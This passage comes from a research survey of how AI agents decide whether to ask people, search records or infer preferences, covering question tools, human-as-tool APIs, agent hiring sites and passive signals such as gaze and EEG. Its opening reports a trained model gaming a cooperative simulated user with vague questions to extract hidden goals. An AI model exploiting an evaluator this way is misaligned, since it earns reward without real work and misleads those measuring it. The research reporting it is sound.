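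At first the model cheated by repeatedly asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information?", which the overly cooperative simulated user answered with the next part of the hidden goal. Deng and colleagues then switched to a stricter simulated user, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

On τ-bench tasks, the trained model asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success across five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0 percent. The choice of reward also mattered. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success was 15.4 percent with no questions and 17.8 percent with the trained model, but 13.2 percent when the reward was another language model's judgment of each question's quality.

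That agent still completed only 18 percent of tasks when the simulated customer explained everything in the first message, so even perfect knowledge of the customer's wishes wouldn't have helped it much. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that most of the uncertainty on τ-bench is about the world. PROUR uses the same reward for its questions to users. For its checks, it replaces the user's goal with the correct next action, so a check earns a reward if the result makes that action more probable.

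A good question can also come too late. In one case, a customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or of the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the question writer asked which one the customer meant.

### When the person doesn't know either

Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a user can usually explain what they want but may not have the missing details. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to measure this for software bugs. They removed information from real bug reports and had models write questions to the person who reported the bug. They counted a question as answerable if it asked for something they had removed. Only about 37 percent of GPT-5's questions met that standard. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a user can see and copy, such as an error message or a version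 number, while many of the others asked how the software worked internally. The measure is rough, because people may know more about a bug than they write down.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask useful questions that users could answer. A coding agent fixed 22.4 percent of the bugs with no questions, 35.6 percent with GPT-5's questions and 36.8 percent with CLARITI's. CLARITI asked three questions per bug on average and GPT-5 about five. In one case where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, CLARITI asked none.

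Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, hardly better than not asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions lower success by cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent, which seems too little to explain such a large drop, so the questions had probably changed in other ways too.

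A system therefore also needs an option for cases where neither the user nor the records can help. The labelling rules in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include "cannot answer" for cases that no realistic question would resolve, and warn against choosing a question merely to be cautious. PROUR has no such option, so if the checking model finds insufficient evidence, the agent must continue with the evidence it has.

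### Simulated users and uncertain labels

These results all come from simulated users, who reply at once and never lose patience. Their answers can also be wrong in ways that a real user's would not be. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 percent contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which the agent asked, so an agent could lose marks for asking a sensible question.

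PROUR's training for checks also depends on one reference solution per task. If there are two valid ways to handle a return, a check that supports the one not in the reference solution may receive no reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reference action isn't the only valid one.

A more basic problem is that the labels behind PROUR's thresholds separate facts from preferences, which isn't quite the same as separating what the records contain from what only the user can supply. The labelling instructions count a customer's order number or e-mail address as a fact about the world, even when the assistant would have to ask the customer for it. A system tuned to these labels might search for an e-mail address when it should ask for it.

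Li and colleagues set the thresholds on retail tasks and used them unchanged for airline and telecom tasks, so they don't necessarily need to be reset for each domain. They do need retuning for a new model. When the team switched to GLM-4-32B, tuning the thresholds for that model raised success from 33.26 to 37.00 percent.

Researchers can try each source and compare the results instead of labelling the right one in advance. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saved 378 simulated tasks at a total of 1,036 points. From each point, they continued the task once for every permitted option: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each result by task success, minus penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions. They then trained a controller, SURE-Act, to predict which option would score best.

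One study compared 18 ways of choosing between options such as searching and asking a person against the best single option for each group of tasks. Always searching scored only 0.007 below that best option, while always asking scored 0.165 below it. Simple rules based on the model's confidence also fell slightly short. SURE-Act scored 0.009 above the best single option, but that lead may not carry over to new kinds of task. In full runs, SURE-Act raised average task scores but also led to more unauthorised irreversible actions.

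When Liu, Jiao and colleagues repeated the trials three times, the best option also changed at 345 of the 725 points that the trials had in common. So a single run with agents like these is weak evidence about whether a question should have gone to the user or to a search.

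## What does it mean to treat a person as a tool?

An agent may have to choose between searching the records and asking the manager, and many developers let it do both the same way, by calling a function. The model already has a list of functions, such as a mail search and a calculator, and the developer adds one that sends a question to a person and returns the reply. The person is then listed as a human tool, with a description, an input and an output like the other functions.

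### From crowd workers to question tools

Programs called on people long before language models could. VizWiz, which Bigham and colleagues presented in 2010, let blind people photograph something, ask about it and get an answer from online workers in nearly real time. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) count it among the early systems that treated people as services available on demand. In most of those systems, a fixed procedure determined when to call someone, while the newer idea is to let the AI model decide.

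In 2023, LangChain, a software library for building agents, offered a way for agents to call a person as a tool. Its *Human as a tool* recommends this for an agent "when it is confused". In the sample run, an agent with a calculator and a human tool has to find out Eric Zhu's birthday. The model writes that it doesn't know Eric Zhu and should ask a human. The person types "last week", which the model describes as not very helpful, so it asks for the specific date and gets "august 1st". It then uses the calculator to check whether 2021 was a leap year, although nobody had asked for this, and includes the result in its answer.

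LangChain's question appeared on the command line, so someone had to be at the computer to answer it. HumanLayer's *Human as Tool* describes a service that reaches people elsewhere, by email, text message, WhatsApp or Slack. A developer can also list several people as separate tools, and the model could then choose between the manager and an accountant much as it chooses between two databases.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, introduced a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool that the model has already called send its own request to the user (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Suppose the assistant calls a mail tool to send the report to "Sam". If the tool finds two Sams, it can send the manager a form with both names, even if the model was sure the manager meant Patel.

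Current coding agents have question tools built in. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* says that Claude turns to the user when it needs permission to use a tool or has a clarifying question. To ask a clarifying question, Claude calls a tool named AskUserQuestion and writes both the question and the possible answers. Qoder, another coding agent, has a tool of the same name and also separates clarifying questions from permission requests.

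OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar tool. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, includes a change from early 2026 that restricted the tool to "Plan mode" and told the model in its default mode that the tool was unavailable. OpenAI may have changed this since.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the office assistant has a tool named ask_manager. Before the model acts, it receives a written description of every tool. This one might read, "Ask the manager a question. Use this when a request has more than one reasonable meaning and the records don't settle which." In HumanLayer's software, the description comes from an ordinary function's name, the types of its inputs and the comment the programmer wrote above the code. The wording matters because it may be the only guidance the model gets on when to call the tool.

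The model reads the request to send the report to Sam and finds two Sams in the address book. It then calls ask_manager with the question "Should the report go to Sam Patel in accounts or Sam Lindgren at the supplier?"

Ordinary software receives the call, sends the manager the question and suspends the run. The model doesn't have to keep working during the wait, so the software only needs to store the conversation and any unfinished work. For long waits, *Human in the loop*, a guide to another agent library, LlamaIndex, suggests saving all this to a database or file and resuming later.

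When the manager replies "Lindgren", the software adds the word to the conversation as the tool's result, just as it would add the text of a search result, and runs the model again. According to LlamaIndex, a developer could have a second agent supply the reply, and the first agent would receive it in the same way. A log showing that an agent consulted its human tool therefore doesn't prove that a human answered.

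The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles the suspension differently. Until July 2026, a tool's server could question the user while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Now the server ends the call by returning a list of what it still needs. In an example from MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests* guide, a tool that sets up a database needs to know the region. The application asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer and a token that lets the server pick up where it stopped.

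The standard Python software for MCP limits how long this can go on. Its more automated version seals the token, which expires after ten minutes by default. If the user takes longer than that to answer, the application has to start the call again. The application also gives up by default after ten rounds of questions from a tool. If a developer rewords one of the automatically managed questions while an answer is on its way, the server asks the user again instead of applying the old answer to the new wording.

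Every AI system that calls on a person as a tool needs a rule for what to do when the person doesn't reply. The sample code for expense claims in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days. If the agent asked for approval, it can safely treat no reply as a no. A clarification question is harder, because a timeout leaves the agent as unsure as it was before. The developer has to decide whether the agent should then drop the task, ask someone else or go with its best guess, which it could have done without waiting.

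The person may also refuse. The current Model Context Protocol specification suggests offering an alternative to a user who declines, and asking again later if the user closes the window without choosing. LlamaIndex's sample tool for a dangerous task goes ahead only if a particular named person replies with the single word "yes". Even "Yes, go ahead" would stop it, which is inconvenient but errs on the side of safety.

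### Where a confidence rule can go

LangChain's tool has no threshold. The model wrote that it didn't know Eric Zhu, and that was enough to trigger the call.

A developer who wants a threshold can have software, rather than the model, decide when to call the person. The software scores every proposed action, as in the phone agent OS-Kairos, and calls the person whenever the score is too low. The developer can instead put the threshold in the tool's description, for example "use this if you are less than 80 percent sure". The model then has to estimate its confidence and apply the rule, and a mistake in either can mean a missed call. Software can also screen the model's calls before they reach the person and pass on only those with low scores. This spares the person some needless questions but can't add calls the model didn't make.

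Without a confidence score, the model's own judgement determines when the assistant asks a person. The advantage is that the model can consider things a score leaves out, such as whether the answer is probably in the mail archive or whether a mistake would be easy to correct. But the company can't apply the cost rule. It can still work out that the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 90 percent, but the assistant produces no figure to compare with that threshold.

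The remaining option is to reword the instructions and observe the effect. In a guide to its GPT-5.3 Codex model, OpenAI recommends prompting for more autonomy when testing the model, but says that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. An agent's help rate on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model would ask for help at work.

Developers also control whether the model can ask at all. If they give Claude a restricted list of tools, Anthropic tells them to include AskUserQuestion, because Claude can't call it otherwise. Developers set up approval gates separately. In OpenAI's Codex they do this through an approval policy, and Anthropic describes a "dontAsk" mode in which its software doesn't send the user approval requests.

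### Calling people for what they do better

Tang and colleagues' system calls a person when the person can do a step better, has knowledge the step needs, or must authorise it, rather than when the system is unsure.

Tang and colleagues were responding to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They summarise it as finding that working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI on their own, and often made results worse when the AI was better.

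Tang and colleagues suspect that the problem is how people and AI usually share the work. The person divides up the task, keeps track of it and checks the results, even where the AI could do these things more consistently. The pattern may have a simpler explanation. Under the cost rule, a system makes more errors if it defers to someone who is right less often than it is, whoever organises the work. If that is the main cause, putting the AI in charge will help only if it also stops deferring to people on questions they answer less accurately than it does.

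In the Human Tool system, each participant first answers eight multiple-choice questions. Some cover capabilities, such as creativity and planning skills. Others cover information, including expert knowledge, private facts and how clear the person's preferences are. The rest cover authority, specifically which decisions the person wants to keep and what personal information the AI may use. The answers become a profile in the model's prompt. A sample profile describes a traveller called Alice, who leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones alone and is cautious about sharing information.

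The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then breaks the task into smaller steps and labels each one as work for itself or for the user. It has to involve the user when a step requires any of the following:

- a decision
- new ideas
- action in the outside world
- professional knowledge
- private information
- a personal preference
- someone to take responsibility
- the user's authorisation

The model's confidence isn't on the list of reasons to ask a person. The model should ask Alice whether to pay more for a comfortable hotel even if it could predict her answer, because the choice is hers. It probably wouldn't ask about a flight number it had got wrong, because looking up flights is its own job, so a system like this can leave people the decisions they want to make and still miss its own mistakes.

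Tang and colleagues tested the system on 32 people. Half planned trips within a budget and half wrote story outlines. Each person spent 15 minutes with the Human Tool system and 15 minutes with an ordinary assistant, which used the same model but let the person lead. The researchers varied which came first. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good.

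| Measure | Human Tool | Ordinary assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% | 0.003 |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 | 0.006 |
| Story win rate, judged by people | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 | 0.016 |

Mental effort in travel planning also seemed to fall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). In interviews, some participants said the ordinary assistant gave them more to manage, such as rewriting prompts and checking results.

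Each task had only 16 participants, all aged 21 to 35. Tang and colleagues also write that, with a few exceptions like the one above, they report only significant results. They used at least half a dozen questionnaires, many with several scales, so a few of the reported differences could be due to chance. This is less likely for the difference in travel accuracy.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Tang and colleagues say the two systems differed only in whether the AI could call the person, but the Human Tool design also includes the profile, the method for dividing up the task, and instructions to encourage the user and use emoji and light humour. Participants credited the clear, step-by-step structure. An assistant that provided the same structure but called nobody might have done nearly as well.

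The study also has no condition in which GPT-4o worked alone, so it can't show whether either of its two ways of working together avoids the problem that Vaccaro and colleagues found, where adding a person makes a capable AI do worse. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to give users more control.

### Learning how to question an expert

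Someone who has the missing knowledge may still give an answer that the agent can't use. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) studied this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The paper's basic agent, told to make a stone pickaxe, might try to mine stone with its bare hands. Even if it knows that it needs a wooden pickaxe first, it may wander around on the surface because it doesn't know that digging down is the best way to find stone.

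In AHCE, the agent calls an expert after more than three failures in a row, rather than when its confidence is low. A subtask counts as failed when it takes too many steps. This rule can catch a confident mistake that a confidence threshold would miss, because an agent that is certain it can mine stone by hand will still fail to get any. But the rule works only where failures are visible and do little harm. An assistant that followed it would have to send the report to the wrong Sam four times before asking.

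A separate language model then handles the conversation with the expert. Wang and colleagues trained it by trial and error on general questions that take several steps to answer, none of them about Minecraft. It learned to reason, request missing information, read the result and request more if necessary. It writes its requests as search queries, which the software delivers to a person. Afterward, it turns the expert's advice into a plan for the agent.

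Ten people with Minecraft experience served as experts, each for one attempt at 15 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a version without the trained model, in which the expert read the agent's log and gave advice directly.

| Method | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | none |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
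| Smaller trained model asks | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Larger trained model asks | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

On hard tasks, success rose by 72 percentage points. Simply having an expert accounted for 58 of those points, and the larger trained model added the other 14. That model also reduced the expert's time by about three-quarters, which may matter more to a company whose experts are busy.

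Wang and colleagues varied how many times the agent could fail before asking the expert for help. For the stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30 percent to 10 percent. Above three, the success rate dropped sharply, apparently because the agent was in situations it couldn't escape alone. For a wooden sword, which takes fewer steps, the limit could go up to five without harm. The best limit therefore depends on the task, as the best confidence threshold does.

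The time figures start when the expert begins reading the question, so they exclude any wait for a busy expert. Wang and colleagues argue that only a human can currently give this kind of advice, but they didn't test a stronger model or a game guide in the expert's place. Many people have written down that mining stone requires a pickaxe, so at least some of the experts' advice was probably available without taking up an expert's time.

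### How a person differs from a software tool

A programmer who calls a calculator can assume that it will respond at once and return the same result every time, without refusal. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds for people, who vary in their speed and answers, may refuse or negotiate, and have limited attention.

Developers have done more to handle delay than any other difference between a person and a software tool. Cloudflare expects an elicitation to take minutes, but its software can hold an approval for months or years. By then the answer may be out of date. If the manager approves an e-mail to Patel in March and the assistant sends it in June, Patel may have left. An agent that resumes after a long wait should check that the facts behind the question are still true.

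Fatigue can change both a person's accuracy and the cost of asking them a question, which the cost rule treats as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a search engine, whose hundredth result of the day is as good as its first. A manager's hundredth answer is probably worse than the first, and the question is likely to try the manager's patience more. Each question can therefore make later ones less worthwhile, so a system that considers them one at a time will tend to ask too many.

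People are also inconsistent, often for good reasons. Software can store the result of a sum and reuse it forever, but reusing a stored preference is riskier, because the manager may have wanted Patel to get the report last quarter and want Lindgren to get it now. If an agent asks again and gets a different answer, it can't tell from the text alone whether the manager changed their mind, misread the question or made a mistake.

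A person has rights that a function doesn't have, including the right not to answer. MCP requires applications to show users which server is requesting information and to let them review their answers before sending them. Tools may not collect passwords or payment details through an ordinary form. They must direct the user to a separate web page, so that these details don't pass through the AI model.

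Unlike most tools, a person often has authority over the caller. The manager can reply that the report shouldn't go to anyone, give the assistant a different job or switch it off. A form that offers only "Patel" and "Lindgren" allows none of these responses, so a question tool should also accept free text and have an obvious way to stop the task. Tang and colleagues insist that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and doesn't reduce human authority, but the name alone doesn't determine whether people keep that authority in practice.

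### The user, the expert and the hired stranger

An agent's own user knows what the task is for, can authorise actions and is affected by the result. An expert may know the subject much better but have no idea what the user wants. The Minecraft players in Wang and colleagues' study could explain where to find stone, but they couldn't have said whether someone else wanted a pickaxe. A stranger hired for one job typically has neither the user's authority nor an expert's knowledge, and mainly provides physical labour where it is needed.

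RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire such people through MCP or another programming interface. The agent or its owner describes the task and the proof required, and RentAHuman holds the payment until the customer approves the work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. That person was a tool in the full sense, because the agent itself identified the need and called someone to meet it.

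It's hard to tell how often this happens. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of 303 listings collected in February, about a third, came through MCP or the other programming interface. The median pay was $25 per worker. People can use these interfaces too, and an agent can operate the ordinary website, so the share of listings from agents could be lower or higher than a third.

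In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. The listings' labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots. These labels are weak evidence, because in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample all 99 listings from the programming interfaces were labelled "human". A count based on labels could therefore miss many agents.

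*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) quotes RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that people who run or use agents post most of the site's listings. It also describes an artist who, to try out the site, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that falsely read "An AI hired me for this job."

Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers have no reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent has hired them. They may not know what the job is for either. Some of the listings involved fraud or impersonation, and simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. A manager who gets a strange question from an assistant knows enough about the business to object, but a stranger who sees one small step of a plan may have no reason to. Calling a stranger therefore adds much less protection than calling the user.

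The caller can't see whether the stranger has done the job, so it asks for evidence. Of the 779 listings YeckehZaare examined, 37 percent asked for a photograph and 31 percent for proof of identity. Among listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75 percent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis to test, because the agent listings came from only 20 account names and the comparison was chosen after looking at the data.

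The arrangement has been unreliable for workers. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. A member of Mehta and Deshkumar's team applied for and completed a small job, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. More than half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample had already been cancelled.

There are also far more people for hire than jobs. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, while YeckehZaare's searches in May returned fewer than a thousand listings of any kind. Two rival sites were nearly empty. When YeckehZaare checked them again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

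## How do systems that never ask find out what a person wants?

Passive systems rely on behaviour or signals and never ask the person a question. Examples are the assistant that chooses Patel because of past e-mails and a chatbot whose developer retrains it on the complaints in old conversations.

Many passive systems still depended on questions at an earlier stage. To find out which mouse movements or brain signals go with satisfaction, researchers first had to ask people whether they were satisfied.

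Some writers use "passive" differently. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a "passive user", who answers only when asked. A system learns nothing from such a user unless it asks. A "passive brain-computer interface" reads brain activity that the user doesn't produce on purpose.

### Later messages and edits

When an AI system gets something wrong, the user often complains, rephrases the request or gives up. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used these reactions to train a model without asking anyone to rate it. In their task, a person and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person described three to five of them over several messages, and the model had to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns.

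After each round of games, an untrained copy of the model read the conversations and classified the person's replies as positive or negative feedback on the model's previous move. In the most successful version, Chen and colleagues then retrained the model only on moves that drew positive replies, and its success rate rose from 31 to 82 percent over six rounds. To check whether people had just learned to give better instructions, the researchers brought back the original model for the last round, and it won only 33 percent of its games.

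Versions that also learned from negative replies generally did worse. "Try again" rules out one selection but leaves many others possible. The method also needs protection against malicious users, who could praise harmful answers. Chen and colleagues tested it on only one narrow game.

The system gets this kind of evidence after it has made the mistake. A player can deselect a shape, but if the system sends a report to the wrong Sam, a supplier, then "No, I meant the other Sam" comes too late once the supplier has read it.

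An edit is more informative than a complaint because it contains the version the user wanted. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compares its method with CIPHER, a 2024 system that infers preferences from the differences between an AI's output and the user's edited version. The reason for an edit can still be unclear. If the manager deletes the friendly greeting from three e-mails, they may dislike greetings or think that greeting was unsuitable for those three recipients.

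### Mouse and eye movements

Only 1 to 3 percent of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to work cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They therefore studied signals that nearly every user produces. They had 59 online workers put 1,336 questions to chatbots and recorded each worker's mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second, using an ordinary webcam for the gaze. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, and the researchers tried to predict that choice from the recordings.

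| Evidence | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | about 55% |
| Eye movements and text length | 61% |
| Mouse movements and text length | 63% |
| All of these except the full text | 64% |

People tended to read further into an answer they liked. Their mouse followed their eyes through long answers because they had to scroll, but it often didn't on short ones, so the gaze data was more useful there.

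The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later tested on, which can inflate accuracy. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 percent. Even at 64 percent, the system misjudges more than a third of choices. That may be good enough for training a model on thousands of conversations, but not for deciding who should receive a single confidential report.

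The team also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and another model scored their answers on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from mouse movements and text length raised the scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text and 0.11 for the choices the workers had stated. This doesn't mean mouse movements reveal preferences better than people's own answers do, because the training methods differed. The method used for the predictions gave more weight to confident ones, but the workers' choices had no confidence scores, so they required a different method.

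### Brain signals

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at people who can't easily speak, type or move a mouse, although its ten participants were healthy. Each participant looked at 130 AI-generated images with the prompts behind them and rated each image as satisfactory or not, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The best classifier identified the rating from the EEG 81 percent of the time. Participants rated every image twice in quick succession, and the researchers discarded the trials in which the two ratings disagreed, which excluded the cases where people were least sure.

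Zhang and colleagues then connected the classifier to image generators. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the prompt and the generator made a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied the participant rose from 65 percent on the first attempt to 92 percent at the end. But they didn't compare this system with one that simply made more attempts, or with one that let the user press a button. The EEG showed only that the person was dissatisfied, so the model had to guess what to change.

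Another method, fNIRS, uses infrared light to measure blood flow near the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two video games. Classifiers distinguished good performance from poor with an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For people whose data the classifiers hadn't seen, scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised them only to between 0.52 and 0.57. The labels recorded how well the software or the player was doing, so even a perfect classifier would not have shown what the person wanted instead.

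Brain signals are harder still to interpret in ordinary conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for agreement, calibrated on two people who each mentally judged 534 cursor movements. It was right 67 percent of the time for one and 64 percent for the other. When they talked to an AI, the classifier's output fluctuated constantly instead of responding to particular events, and the researchers didn't pursue a statistical test. For someone who can speak, saying which Sam they mean is far less work than the calibration.

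### Demonstrations

A person can also show a robot what to do, for example by guiding its arm or driving a car. A simple system copies the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal that would explain them, so the robot can pursue the same goal in situations it hasn't seen.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, describe a common version. The robot gives each possible movement a reward R, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. It has to learn the weights, which represent how much the person cares about each feature. It assumes that people usually choose movements with higher rewards but sometimes make mistakes:

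P(movement, given the weights) ∝ exp(β × R)

The number β describes how reliably the person chooses the movement with the higher reward. If the rewards of two movements differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. The robot starts with a range of possible weights and shifts its belief towards those that make the demonstrations likely.

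This formula allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent difference between what people do and what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned only from its owner's driving would be too aggressive for that owner, and more demonstrations would make it more confident in its mistaken estimate of what the owner wants.

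### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

A system can't learn from behaviour alone which of two goals a person has if both goals predict the same actions in every situation observed so far. Suppose the assistant is considering two explanations for why the six reports went to Patel: either Patel always gets the report, or Patel gets it unless the supplier's contract is up for renewal, in which case Lindgren does. The contract wasn't up for renewal in any of the six quarters, but it is now.

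By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after an observation are

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given rule 1) / P(observation, given rule 2)

Under both rules, each of the six reports was certain to go to Patel, so the fraction is 1 every time. If the assistant started out 70 percent confident in "always Patel", it is still 70 percent confident after six reports, and would be after sixty. A cruder system that only counts past recipients would become more confident after each report, even though it had learned nothing about renewals.

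The assistant can ask, "Does Lindgren get the report when the contract is up for renewal?" The two rules predict opposite answers. If the manager answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time, a yes raises the probability of the renewal rule from 30 to 89 percent. A passive system would have to wait for a quarter with a renewal and watch what the manager does, or guess if it is sending the reports itself by then.

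Bıyık and colleagues give a similar example about driving. A person shows a car how to merge in front of several ordinary drivers, and the car then meets an aggressive one. Many driving styles fit the demonstrations, and some of them would now cause an accident.

Not every ambiguity of this kind matters. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that a user's choice of A over B fits rewards of 100 and 50 just as well as rewards of 50 and 0, because in the standard model of such choices, the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the rewards. The system should pick A in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which rewards are right. But suppose it could also do nothing, which is worth 20 to the user. If A becomes unavailable, B is better than nothing under the first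 pair of rewards and worse under the second. The system could find out which by asking the user to choose between B and nothing, but not by repeating the choice between A and B.

A question therefore has to be about something that differs between the person's possible goals, and someone has to think of it. In an example from Tsaknakis and colleagues, a traveller asks for restaurants in Mumbai without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about diet in its fifth, after asking about cuisines, regions, local dishes and festivals. Across three kinds of task, the four models they tested uncovered the hidden information in 32 to 98 percent of cases.

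The person must also be able to answer the question. If a car estimates that its owner prefers to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 might divide the range most evenly, but hardly anyone could feel the difference. Bıyık and colleagues' robot therefore chooses questions for information gain, taking into account how unsure it predicts the person would be about the answer.

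### What observation does better

The main advantage of passive evidence is its quantity. A computer mouse produces data all day without extra effort from its user. Questions interrupt people, and work that Chang and colleagues cite suggests that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. One observation can also contain more information than one answer. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, while a demonstration can show the speed, timing and style of a whole movement.

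Behaviour can also reveal preferences that nobody thought to ask about. An assistant that never asks whether the manager minds e-mails going out at midnight could still notice that the manager always reschedules them for the morning.

People's answers aren't fully reliable either. Zhang and colleagues needed a rule for participants who changed their rating of an image within seconds. A manager may say that every report should be short and then repeatedly ask for the missing details. The requests are probably better evidence of what the manager wants than the statement, though the manager may also have changed their mind.

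Passive evidence is easy to collect, which also makes it a threat to privacy. When a system asks a question, the person knows it is collecting information and can refuse to answer. Mouse tracking gives people no such notice or chance to refuse unless the developer adds them. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent, and Zhang and colleagues call for safeguards against unauthorised decoding of people's thoughts and feelings. Consent to one use may not cover another, since a recording made to improve image generation could also reveal a person's mood.

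### Robots that ask and people who watch

Robotics has some of the most direct comparisons between asking and not asking. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy an expert, but small errors can take it into situations the expert never demonstrated. A method called DAgger deals with this by having the expert label the right action in the situations the robot reaches. Labelling all of them takes a great deal of the expert's time, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, so later methods try to involve the expert only when necessary.

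In a human-gated method, a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems to be in trouble. The robot learns from these corrections but never requests one, so it is a passive system. *HG-DAgger*, which introduced the approach, lets the person decide when to take over because the controls can seem to lag when software keeps switching control between the robot and the expert. Experts may change how they steer to compensate, and the robot then learns behaviour that the experts wouldn't normally show.

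The drawback is that the person can't look away. In a robot-gated method, the robot decides when to request help, which lets one person supervise several robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two signs of trouble:

- **Novelty:** The researchers train several versions of the robot's controller on different samples of the expert's data. If the versions disagree strongly about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
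- **Risk:** Another model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. A low estimate means high risk, even in a familiar situation. Bringing a fork close to someone's mouth is an example of a familiar movement with little room for error.

The supervisor only has to choose how often the robot may request help, and the software sets the thresholds to match. If the supervisor allows requests in 1 percent of time steps, the software sets each threshold so that only the top 1 percent of the robot's past situations exceed it. Either sign can trigger a request, so the two together could cover up to 2 percent of those situations. The robot takes control back only when its risk is below the median and its own choice of action is close to the expert's. This stricter condition stops control from passing rapidly back and forth.

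Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of times the person has to take over, L is the time lost in each switch and I is the number of corrective actions each time. Three interventions with a delay of 10 time steps and 20 corrective actions each make a burden of 90. The formula doesn't include time spent watching. A human-gated robot with the same three interventions would also score 90, even if the person had watched it all afternoon.

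In ThriftyDAgger's user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots that had to insert pegs, while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80 percent and the people's performance on their own task by 58 percent. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration. The sample is small, but the second task makes the study informative because it measures what the supervisors could do with the attention they saved.

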